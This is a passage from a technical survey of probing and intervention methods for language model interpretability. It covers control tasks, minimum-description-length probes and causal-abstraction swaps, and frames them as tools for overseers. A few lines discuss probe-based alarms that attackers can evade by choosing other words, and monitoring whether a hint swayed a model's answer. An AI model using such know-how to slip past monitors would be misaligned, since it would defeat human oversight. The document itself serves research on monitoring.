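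Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did little for the probes that most needed constraining. With two hidden layers, selectivity on parts of speech fell from 4.2 to 3.4. Dropout did help the bilinear probe, whose selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early hardly affected the part-of-speech probes but made the larger dependency probes somewhat more selective. Both methods are standard ways to improve performance on new data, and memorising a word's tag also improves performance on new data, so there is no particular reason to expect either method to prevent it.

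Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were only slightly more accurate on real tags with ELMo's second layer (about 96.6 per cent) than with an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors (96.3), while the first layer scored 97.2. Accuracy on random tags differed more, at 75.7 per cent for the untrained network, 71.2 for the first layer and 65.2 for the second. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer rely more on something ELMo learned about grammar, because word identity is harder to read from that layer. This inference is reasonable, but the scores don't directly show how a probe predicted the real tags.

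### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject choosing a weaker probe on purpose. Switching to a weaker probe because it is more selective gives a worse estimate of the mutual information.

They also argue that learning the task is all a probe can do. Every probe, including a linear one, must learn from labelled examples how the labels depend on the activations. If it then predicts the labels of new cases from their activations, the activations contained the information. Calling some of these successes "extracting" and others "learning" requires a measure of how easy the extraction was. The number of layers is a poor measure, since a single hidden layer of sufficient size can approximate any continuous function.

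They object more specifically to control tasks because random tags remove the ambiguity of language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution is then a look-up table with no learned weights, which returns the tag it saw in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. If 3 per cent of test words are new and the guess is wrong for 87 per cent of those, the table is 97.4 per cent accurate. They also object that selectivity penalises a probe for memorising words, which people do too when they learn a language.

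In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe with a hidden layer often mistook the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural name, perhaps because it combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name. Hewitt and Liang saw this as a danger of expressive probes. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the expressive probe made fewer mistakes overall, so it is the less misleading guide to what the activations contain.

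Their most radical conclusion is that, with a perfect probe, comparing BERT's activations with a word's identity would measure how much context matters in the language and reveal nothing about BERT. This follows because activations can't hold more information than the text.

Pimentel and colleagues replace control tasks with control functions, which keep the labels unchanged and degrade the activations. One such function keeps only the word's identity and looks up its fastText vector. The gain is the information about the labels in the full activations minus the information left in the degraded ones. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. For the labels of dependency links, such as "subject" or "object", it was positive in all eleven but never above about 12 per cent.

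That figure, from English, is a share of the label's total entropy of 4.48 bits. The fastText probe had a loss of 1.00 bits and the BERT probe 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left. Pimentel and colleagues present the gain as small, but it could not have been a large share of the total entropy, because a word's identity already reveals so much about its role.

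### Whether random labels are absent from the activations

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction with an identity:

log loss = H(Y) − I(Y; A) + KL.

The KL term measures how far the probe's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned to use them well. For example, if H(Y) is 2 bits, the loss is 0.5 bits whether the activations carry 1.8 bits of information about Y and the probe is 0.3 bits short of ideal, or they carry 1.5 bits and the probe is ideal.

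The identity is correct, but it doesn't distinguish between the two cases that worried Hewitt and Liang. A probe may read a tag that the network has already computed, or it may recognise the word and look up the tag itself. The mutual information and the KL divergence can be the same in both cases.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly the same thing. Each method subtracts the loss on the real task from the loss on a baseline. For a fixed set of activations, the result in both cases is

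constant + KL(baseline) − KL(real task).

Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, but in Hewitt and Liang's task the word determines the label and can be identified from the activations. If the labels were independent, no probe could do better than guessing the most common tag, yet the probe with a hidden layer reached 92.8 per cent accuracy. The formula still holds for fixed activations, because the term it omits is another constant. But the first KL then measures how badly the probe memorised the control labels. A perfect probe, with both KLs at zero, would therefore score lower than a probe that learned only the real task, which is the problem Pimentel and colleagues complained about.

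The experiments are weaker support than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They trained probes with over 10,000 configurations and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. A simpler explanation is that all of these rankings are unstable.

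Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested whether the probe alone explains success on random labels. If it does, the probe should do equally well on any network. They compared GPT-2, an early language model, with a copy whose weights they had reset to random values. On random labels, a linear probe's accuracy was 48.8 per cent with the trained network and 35.8 per cent with the reset one. The accuracy of a probe with a hidden layer fell from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent.

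The prompting method has no separate classifier. It puts the question to the model as a prompt, with a short trained prefix in front, and reads the answer from the model's next-token probabilities. Its accuracy on random tags fell from 74.5 per cent with trained GPT-2 to 7.7 per cent with the reset network. The two standard checks on a probe give conflicting results for this method. On trained GPT-2, prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8. But on the reset network, where a probe that learns nothing by itself should fail on the real tags, prompting was right 13.1 per cent of the time, barely above the 12.6 from always guessing the most common tag, while the probe with a hidden layer reached 47.9.

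Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on both the probe and the activations. GPT-2 was not trained on the random tags, but training made the words easier to recognise, and each word determines its tag. In ELMo, by contrast, probes memorised the tags most easily from the untrained network. This may be because that network still received trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2.

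### Measuring ease by the number of examples

Pimentel and Cotterell's measure, for an agent that has learned from N examples, is one way to make "ease of extraction" precise. They call it Bayesian mutual information:

I_N(A → Y) = (loss without A after N examples) − (loss with A after N examples).

Both losses are averages over the true distribution, so a mistaken belief can make the result negative. Suppose A and Y are two unrelated fair coins, and an agent with no data believes they match with probability 2/3. Its loss is 1 bit without A and 1.085 bits with A, so A provides −0.085 bits.

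Pimentel and Cotterell plotted this quantity for probes trained on anything from one example to a whole annotated collection, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. In a comparison close to a control task, they gave each word either its fastText vector, which resembles the vectors of related words, or a fixed random vector. Both identify the word, so both have the same mutual information with its part of speech. With few examples, the random vectors were much less useful, because what a probe learns about one word's random vector doesn't apply to other words. In English, they were nearly as useful as the fastText vectors once there was enough data.

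The curves can also rank networks that a perfect probe could not distinguish. In English, information was easiest to extract from ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The part-of-speech curves had nearly levelled off in three of the languages, but the dependency-label curves were still rising, so a single score taken at the end of one of them would partly measure the size of the dataset.

### Which measurement an overseer needs

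The two sides of this dispute measured different things. Pimentel and colleagues estimate how much any reader could learn from the activations. Hewitt and Liang compare how easily one kind of probe learns real labels and arbitrary ones. The Bayesian measure describes how much a learner can learn from a given number of examples. An overseer may need any of these measures, depending on the question.

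| What the overseer wants to know | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Could somebody read this property from the activations? | The lowest loss of the strongest probes available, with as much data as possible |
| Has the network put the property into a form that needs little further work? | The score of a simple probe, alongside its score on a control task |
| Will a probe work with the labelled examples at hand? | Its score after training on that number of examples |
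| Will an alarm catch new cases? | Its score on new cases like those it will meet in use |

A developer who wants to know whether stored activations would reveal a user's medical condition should use the strongest probe available, since a thief could do the same. Even if that probe fails, a stronger one might succeed. A researcher who claims that a model represents its answer as swayed by a hint needs a simple probe and a control task, because a strong probe might compare the answer with the hint itself. A probe used as an alarm can rely on memorisation as long as it works on the cases it will be used for. However, one that has memorised the vocabulary of known attacks may work well only until attackers choose other words.

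### Control tasks on current language models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, repeated the comparison on 25 models and six languages. Their probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. For both properties, probes with 64 hidden units were less selective on average than linear probes. They concluded that the extra capacity mostly picks up spurious correlations.

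Halfway through Llama-3-8B, for example, the linear probe identified 97.4 per cent of English inflections and the larger probe 97.7. On random labels, their accuracies were 49.2 and 56.3 per cent, giving selectivities of 48.2 and 41.4 points. The larger probe had almost no room to improve on the real labels but plenty on the random ones, so its selectivity was likely to be lower however it predicted inflections. The result is a good reason to prefer the linear probe here, but it doesn't show that the larger probe relied on memorised words to predict inflections.

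The results for lexemes are even harder to interpret. Selectivity was low throughout, between about −1 and 18 points for linear probes in English. A word form nearly always has the same lexeme, just as it always has the same random label, so the real task also consists mostly of memorising words. One would therefore expect low selectivity even from a network that represents lexemes well.

In Turkish, however, the larger probe was more selective than the linear probe for several models. It was also more selective for inflection in the English results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it may have trained badly there, since at the first layer it got only 66.6 per cent of real inflections right, compared with 91.3 per cent for the linear probe. A poorly trained probe can look selective because it fails to memorise the random labels.

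Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the method to models that reason in writing. They copied the activations at one token of a model's reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. A token's activations counted as "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer. Linear probes predicted this label with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B across 25 reasoning tasks.

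A probe might get such a score by detecting how far into the reasoning a token is, since activations from early tokens recover the answer more often. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran two controls for position. The first gives every token at a given position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only from position. The mean AUROC was 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen. The second shuffles the real labels among tokens at the same position in different questions, so a probe can learn only each position's true success rate. The mean AUROC was 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen.

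All 50 probes beat the second control, and 49 beat the first. The exception was Qwen's probe for questions about causation, whose AUROC of 0.52 was close to chance. Position therefore explains little of the probes' success, but question difficulty might explain it. Some questions may be easy enough that activations from most of their tokens recover the answer. A probe could then pass the test by recognising easy questions, without detecting anything specific to the token. It would do well on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones, because shuffling breaks the link between a question and its labels.

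### What a control task cannot rule out

Low selectivity doesn't show that a property is missing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes probes that predict how far each word is from the word it depends on and how deep it sits in the sentence's structure. Selectivity was negative throughout the training of both language models because word identity was easier to read than the true labels. But it rose steadily, which suggests that the structure was becoming easier to read from the models.

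Each control task also covers only the kind of memorising its designer had in mind. Hewitt and Liang's version needs units that recur, like words. A property of a whole transcript, such as whether a hint swayed the answer, has no obvious equivalent, so an overseer has to work out what a probe might recognise instead, such as the question, the prompt template or the length. Sometimes a better split of the data removes the problem. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, none of the test words occur in training, so memorising words doesn't help.

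The most important gap is that a probe can compute a property without memorising anything. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. This claim is too strong if "encode" means that the network computed the property. In the toy example of the swayed answer, a probe with two hidden units detects perfectly whether a and b differ, though the network may never compare them. Suppose the probe also receives 14 bits that identify one of 10,000 words. It would have only 37 weights, far too few to store a random yes or no for each word, so it would do little better than chance on the control task. Its selectivity would be close to 50 points, the highest possible for a balanced yes-or-no question, even though the probe did all of the comparing itself.

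A linear probe can also compute part of the answer itself. If a network's activations encode the letter at each position in a word, the probe can count the r's in "strawberry" with a weighted sum, whether or not the network counts them.

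## Probing experiments that charge for the probe's complexity

A probe that memorises a label for every word can be as accurate as one that applies a simple rule, but the memorising probe takes far more bits to write down. Control tasks expose this difference through a second experiment with random labels. Another approach is to count the bits needed to write down the probe in the original experiment.

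The idea comes from data compression. Suppose a sender has the activations and the yes-or-no labels for 1,000 cases, and wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If the labels are balanced and the sender ignores the activations, this takes 1,000 bits. If the labels follow a pattern in the activations, the sender can transmit the pattern and then only what the pattern leaves uncertain. The total number of bits sent is the description length of the labels.

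### Why log loss is a code length

A code assigns a string of bits to each possible message. The receiver has to know where one string stops and the next starts, so no string may be the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition. A string of length l claims a fraction 2^(−l) of all longer strings, namely those that begin with it, and two strings can't claim the same ones. The lengths therefore satisfy Kraft's inequality,

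Σ 2^(−l(y)) ≤ 1.

Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality belong to some code. If a probe gives label y the probability q(y), the lengths −log₂ q(y) satisfy it, because probabilities sum to 1. The probe's predictions thus define a code in which each label takes −log₂ q(y) bits, which is the probe's log loss on that label. The four strings above have these lengths when the labels' probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. Other probabilities can give fractional lengths, but the sender can encode all the labels as one long message and round up only once, which adds less than 1 bit.

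### Why the probe costs bits too

To decode the labels, the receiver needs the probabilities the sender used, and therefore the trained probe. If the message length didn't include the probe's description, the sender could pick a probe that had memorised every label, and the labels would then take zero bits. Kraft's inequality rules this out, because it requires the sum of 2^(−length) over all possible label sequences to be at most 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, so if each had a length of zero, the sum would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes more generally that the inequality applies to a single distribution, so a family of predictors doesn't determine a code by itself.

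The obvious solution is to send the probe's weights first and then the labels:

L = L(weights) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | aᵢ).

Counting the bits needed to store every weight at full precision is unworkable for a large probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used a probe with about 2 million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take 66 million bits, while all the labels in their main experiment take 5.2 million bits to encode without any probe.

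They used two cheaper methods. In the variational code, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a prior α, which is a probability distribution over the weights. The sender then describes the weights by a second distribution, β, which is only as precise as good predictions require. The cost is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E[Σ −log₂ p_w(yᵢ | aᵢ)],

where E averages over weights w drawn from β. The KL term is the price of the probe, and the other term is the price of the labels. Training minimises the sum.

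Suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits to encode. Reducing β's standard deviation to 0.01 increases this to 6.6 bits. A weight that the probe doesn't need can keep its prior distribution, which takes no bits to encode.

Although the receiver needs actual weights, bits-back coding lets the sender count only the KL term for them. The sender uses part of some other message as the random bits that pick the weights from β. Once the receiver has the labels, it can work out β and recover that part of the message, so the sender can subtract those bits from the code length.

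### Sending the labels in blocks

The online code never sends the weights. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels with a uniform code, which treats all labels as equally likely. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the cost is

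L_online = t₁ log₂ K + Σ (log loss on labels t_j + 1 to t_(j+1), for a probe trained on labels 1 to t_j),

where the sum runs from j = 1 to S − 1.

For example, suppose the sender transmits 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. Probes eventually read properties A and B equally well, but they learn B more slowly.

| Labels in the block | Labels already used for training | A: bits per label | A: bits for the block | B: bits per label | B: bits for the block |
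|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| Total | | | 250 | | 395 |

The final losses are the same, so an overseer who looked only at those would see no difference. The code for B is 145 bits longer because the probe needs more examples before it predicts well. Voita and Titov measure the probe's complexity as the online code length minus the number of bits needed to encode the labels with a fully trained probe. If full training leaves the loss at 0.1 bits per label, this complexity is 150 bits for A and 295 for B.

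### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, which has 950,028 labelled words for training. They compared the real tags with the control task, in which each word has a random tag. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For the online code, the first block was 0.1 per cent of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubled with each block, so they had to train ten probes.

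Layer 0 in the table contains ELMo's word vectors before the model adds context. Each cell lists the result for real tags first, then the result for random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differ by only 5.6 points, but the variational code is 5.5 times as long for the random tags. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. A word's random tag never changes, whereas its real tag may depend on context that this layer lacks. Even at layer 0, the code lengths show that the random tags are harder to learn.

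The variational method also removes hidden units that improve the probe's predictions too little to justify the complexity they add. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had found by trial and error that a much smaller probe was enough for parts of speech, while the variational method found a smaller probe during training.

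A longer code for the random tags is not very surprising. Each word's tag is drawn separately at random, so on average no code can send the tags in fewer bits than the number of different words times the entropy of a tag. The result confirms that memorisation adds to the code length. The comparison of layers 1 and 2 is more informative, because the experiment's design didn't determine the result. The two layers' accuracies on real tags were so close that their ranking depended on the random seed, while their code lengths differed clearly for all five seeds.

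Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but the code for the random tags was longer in all ten. At layer 1, the variational code for the real tags stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits, and the online code between 87 and 96. Voita and Titov conclude that description length removes the need to search for a good probe setting. This is true of the rankings, but the codes for random tags ranged from 468 to 648 kilobits with the variational method and from 477 to 790 with the online one. The smallest probes gave the longest of these codes because they were bad at memorising.

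### A network with random weights

In a second experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, probes on layer 1 were 97.8 per cent accurate with the trained network and 95.7 per cent with the random one. The variational codes were 209 kilobits long for the trained network, 273 for the random one and 483 for the word vectors alone.

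Compared with the word vectors, the trained network shortened the code by 274 kilobits, and the network with random weights shortened it by 210, about three-quarters as much. When the task was naming a phrase's type, the random network shortened the code by about half as much as the trained one. Random weights still mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe can use that information. A short code therefore doesn't show that the network learned the property in training unless it is compared with the code for an untrained network.

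The two methods mostly agreed across seven tasks. Voita and Titov call this surprising because earlier work on images had found variational codes to be much longer than online ones. The methods differed on coreference, where the probe predicts whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At layer 2, the variational code was 54 kilobits for the random network and 57 for the trained one, while the online code was 65 kilobits for the random network and 55 for the trained one.

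### What a code length means for an overseer

Labelled examples are often an overseer's scarcest resource, since each may take a second run of the model, as with the swayed answers. With 200 labelled examples, the overseer in the worked example would get a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits for property A but 0.7 for property B. The online code adds up the losses along this learning curve, so its length is an estimate of how much labelled data is needed to read a property. The length of the variational code is an estimate of how complicated the probe has to be. If the final accuracy is high but either code is long, the information is in the activations, but reading it takes a lot of labelled data or a complicated probe.

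A code length can mislead when it is compared with the wrong baseline. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of cases and its activations contain no information about which ones. A sender who knows this rate can transmit 1,000 labels in about 242 bits, slightly fewer than for property A. This is 76 per cent shorter than a uniform code, although the activations contributed nothing. For rare behaviour, the overseer should compare the code with one that uses only the base rate.

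Penalizing a probe's complexity, like using a control task, does little to expose a probe that does a small calculation itself. The probe with two hidden units in the exclusive-or example needs only about seven weights. At 10 bits per weight, describing the probe would take 70 bits, but using it would shorten the encoding of a balanced set of 1,000 labels by nearly 1,000 bits.

### How the set-up affects the result

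The sender and receiver can choose any prior, as long as they choose it before they see the labels. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that an analyst can "hack" the prior to favour particular probes. A prior concentrated near a probe that already works would let the sender describe that probe in very few bits, even if it had millions of finely tuned weights.

The online code has no explicit prior, but it depends on the block schedule. If the sender in the worked example had used one block of 100 labels and another of 900, it would have encoded the last 900 with a probe trained on only the first 100. Property A would then have taken 100 + 900 × 0.5 = 550 bits instead of 250, and B would have taken 955 instead of 395. Smaller blocks avoid this waste but require more training runs. The code length also depends on the order of the examples, so comparisons should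 use the same order or an average over several.

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raise the more basic objection that the number of examples can determine which activations look better. In their example, the input is a string of random bits, and the label depends on whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. One set of activations contains the label with occasional errors, and the other contains the raw input.

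With 100 input bits and a 10 per cent error rate, encoding each label takes 0.47 bits given the noisy label, however many cases there are. With the raw input, each example gives an equation about which bits count. The sender transmits 1 bit for each new equation until there are 100 independent ones, and nothing after that. For 100 labels, the code is 47 bits long with the noisy label and about 100 with the raw input. For 1,000 labels, the lengths are 469 and 100 bits. This calculation also assumes a probe that solves equations. An ordinary neural probe might never find the rule, and its code would then keep growing by about 1 bit per label.

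The same reversal occurred with ELMo. Whitney and colleagues measured online code lengths for the part-of-speech task at two dataset sizes. The code for layer 1 was 14 per cent longer than the code for layer 0 with 461 labels, but 43 per cent shorter with 474,838. A good probe shortens the total code only when there are enough labels to make up for the bits needed to learn it.

They propose fixing a target loss ε instead of a dataset size. One of their measures is simply the number of examples a probe needs to reach the target. The other, surplus description length, adds up the loss above the target:

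SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples. In the worked example with ε = 0.1, this gives 150 bits for A and 295 for B, and neither figure changes if more labels arrive and the loss stays at 0.1. The full code lengths, in contrast, would grow to 1,150 and 1,295 bits for 10,000 labels, which makes the two properties look nearly alike.

For ELMo, Whitney and colleagues set the target at a loss of 0.1. Layer 1 reached it with about 238,000 labels and layer 2 with all 474,838, but layer 0 did not reach it. With 461 labels, no layer reached the target, so the method gave only lower limits. These limits are more useful to an overseer than a ranking that more data would reverse. However, both measures still depend on the training algorithm and the choice of target.

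### Keeping accuracy and complexity separate

A description length gives one bit of probe complexity the same weight as one bit of log loss, whereas *Pareto Probing* doesn't fix their relative weight. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and simpler, and the optimal probes form a frontier. To compare activations by a single number, they use the Pareto hypervolume, which is the area under this frontier within a fixed range of complexity.

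Pimentel et al. (2020) measured the complexity of a linear probe by the rank of its weight matrix and by the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which is small when the matrix has small entries or is close to low rank. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffled the labels among word occurrences and measured how accurately the probe could fit the shuffled training set. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this doesn't give a word the same label each time it appears, so it tests memorisation of individual occurrences.

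Preferring the simplest probes led to an absurd result, because probes with a small nuclear norm did best on one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors both beat BERT at tagging parts of speech at every level of complexity. This happened because the task is too easy. A dictionary that gives each word its usual tag is already 86 per cent accurate in English.

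Penalizing a probe's complexity doesn't help if the task hardly requires the information in question, so the researchers switched to dependency parsing, in which the probe has to predict the grammatical links of a whole sentence. The hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for fixed random word vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25, below fastText's 0.27.

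### Structure and unpredictability

A total code length combines two quantities that matter differently to an overseer. More labels can teach a probe the structure that connects activations to a property, but they can't remove uncertainty that the probe will never resolve. The time-bounded entropy of Finzi and colleagues, H_T, measures the uncertainty that remains for an observer with running time T. They measure the structure by the length of the program that this observer would use, and call it epiplexity, S_T:

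S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Here P* is the program with the lowest total of the two, and P*(X) is the probability it gives to the data X.

The conditional version applies to probing. Its program receives the activations A and assigns probabilities to the labels Y, which gives S_T(Y | A) and H_T(Y | A).

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost maximal time-bounded entropy but nearly constant epiplexity, so an efficient observer can learn almost nothing from it.

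Their experiment with cellular automata shows what lies between noise and triviality. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to take the starting row and predict the row 48 steps later. Under any rule, the starting row determines the answer, so an observer with unlimited computation has no uncertainty.

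- Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was low.
- Under rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly as they trained. Epiplexity was high, and time-bounded entropy was moderate.

Low epiplexity can therefore mean either that a property is very easy to read or that the observer cannot read it. An overseer needs the time-bounded entropy to distinguish the two cases.

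Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area under the training loss curve above the final loss, the same subtraction that gave 150 bits for property A. They warn that this estimate isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit, and that the program it implies might exceed the time limit. A stricter method, which takes 2 to 10 times as long, trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and counts the bits needed to send that data to someone who has the student. The simpler estimates were usually several times larger than the stricter ones but ranked datasets similarly.

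Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a related quantity for a finite dataset:

EDL = (online code length) − n × (final loss on test data).

If the labels are coin tosses, the online code takes 1,000 bits for 1,000 labels and the final loss is 1 bit per label, so the excess is zero. Memorising the training labels doesn't raise the excess, because memorised labels don't help predict new ones. The excess can become negative if training continues until the predictions get worse.

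Donoway and colleagues want to tell whether fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. The difference matters for safety because someone with few examples and little computation may be able to unlock an ability the model already has. Donoway and colleagues caution that their measure describes how much a particular training procedure improves predictions, not what the network represents.

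### Recent uses of description length

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used an online code to test explanations instead of activations. They gave five language models a question and a document that contradicted what the model had learned in training. Four explanation methods scored how much each word of the document had contributed to the answer. A classifier then predicted from the five highest scores whether the model had answered from the document or from memory. An explanation revealed more about which source the model had used if the code needed fewer bits per case.

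Sun and colleagues added this measure because their estimate of mutual information does not penalise complexity and can overfit. The two measures gave similar results. By the mutual-information estimate, replacing words one at a time and recording the effect typically removed about 20 per cent of the uncertainty about the source. A method based on selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from other words, removed about 17 per cent. Two widely used methods, based on gradients and on last-layer attention, each removed about 9 per cent.

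Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, applied online codes to the activations of Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon model that forecasts time series. The inputs were sine waves of 2 to 250 hertz, and linear probes classified each frequency as above or below a threshold. In the model's four decoder blocks, the probes saved nearly all the bits that a uniform code would need. They saved fewer at the output layer, where their average accuracy was 95.7 per cent.

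With random labels, the saving was zero or negative, as it would be for any probe when each example has its own random label.

Pagani and colleagues then removed the information that linear probes could use to tell high frequencies from low ones, and had the model continue the waves. The typical error in its output frequency was 137.7 hertz before the change and at most 140.8 after it. Removing the information only at the output layer reduced the error to 134.3. Removing a property with a very short code therefore made little difference to the model's behaviour. But the test could have shown only a small effect, because the unaltered model reproduced frequencies accurately only up to about 25 hertz, and the researchers estimate that losing all frequency information would produce an error of about 145.

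## Intervention experiments on trained and untrained networks

Researchers test whether a network uses what a probe finds by changing the network's activations and observing its output. Control tasks and description lengths cannot show that the network uses this information.

Deleting a property is only a rough test of whether the network uses it, because it can show only that the output gets worse. Copying the property from one run into another is a stricter test, because a theory of how the network solves its task then predicts a specific new output.

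### Swapping one variable between two sentences

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on language models that had to complete a sentence with the recipient's name. For example, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar ..." should continue with "Juana". The paper proposed an algorithm with a single intermediate variable, the order in which the names recur. If the first two names are A and B, the pattern is ABAB when A is the giver, so the answer is B, and ABBA when B is the giver, so the answer is A.

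A test of whether a model works this way has three steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence about Juana and Kristi, whose pattern is ABBA, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Run it on another sentence, such as one in which Omar and Lena find a coin and Omar gives it away. Here the pattern is ABAB.
3. Go back to the run about Juana and Kristi, replace the part of the activations that supposedly encodes the pattern with the same part from Omar and Lena's sentence, and let the model finish.

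Given the names Juana and Kristi and the pattern ABAB, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". A model that implements the algorithm should therefore switch to "Kristi", which is the wrong answer to the original sentence and doesn't occur in the other sentence. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network produces the same output as the algorithm. Only the two names in the sentence count as possible answers, so guessing scores about 50 per cent.

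Researchers call an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. The two must also agree when nobody intervenes. In practice, researchers set variables only to values that some input can produce, as in the swap above.

Networks seldom keep a variable in neurons of its own, so the swap needs an alignment map. This is an invertible function φ that turns a layer's activations h into equally many new coordinates. Some coordinates belong to the algorithm's variable and the rest are left over. The swapped activations are

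h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source)),

where "base" is the run that continues and "source" is the run that supplies the variable. A method called distributed alignment search trains φ on many swaps until the network gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure accuracy on new swaps.

### A map that does the computing

The result depends on the trained map as well as the network, so the map can perform computation that the researcher attributes to the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small circuit for a task from psychology. Given two pairs of objects, the circuit must output 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise.

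The circuit computes u, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and v, which is the final answer. It then outputs v and never uses u. The proposed algorithm is different: find out whether each pair matches, then compare the two results. Take the map

(u, v) → (u, w), where w = 1 if u = v, and w = 0 otherwise.

In every ordinary run, w is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. The map is invertible, since v is 1 when u = w and 0 otherwise. Suppose both pairs match in the base run, so u, w and v are all 1, and the first pair doesn't match in the source run. The swap sets u to 0 and keeps w at 1, and the inverse map then sets v to 0. The circuit outputs 0, as the algorithm does. Every other swap works too, so the accuracy is 100 per cent, even though the circuit ignores u and the comparison takes place in the map.

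Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the map can be any invertible function. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it, some alignment map makes every swap come out right. The theorem has five assumptions:

- It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, as is almost certain for transformers with random weights.
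- In every layer, for each possible output, some activations would make the rest of the network produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

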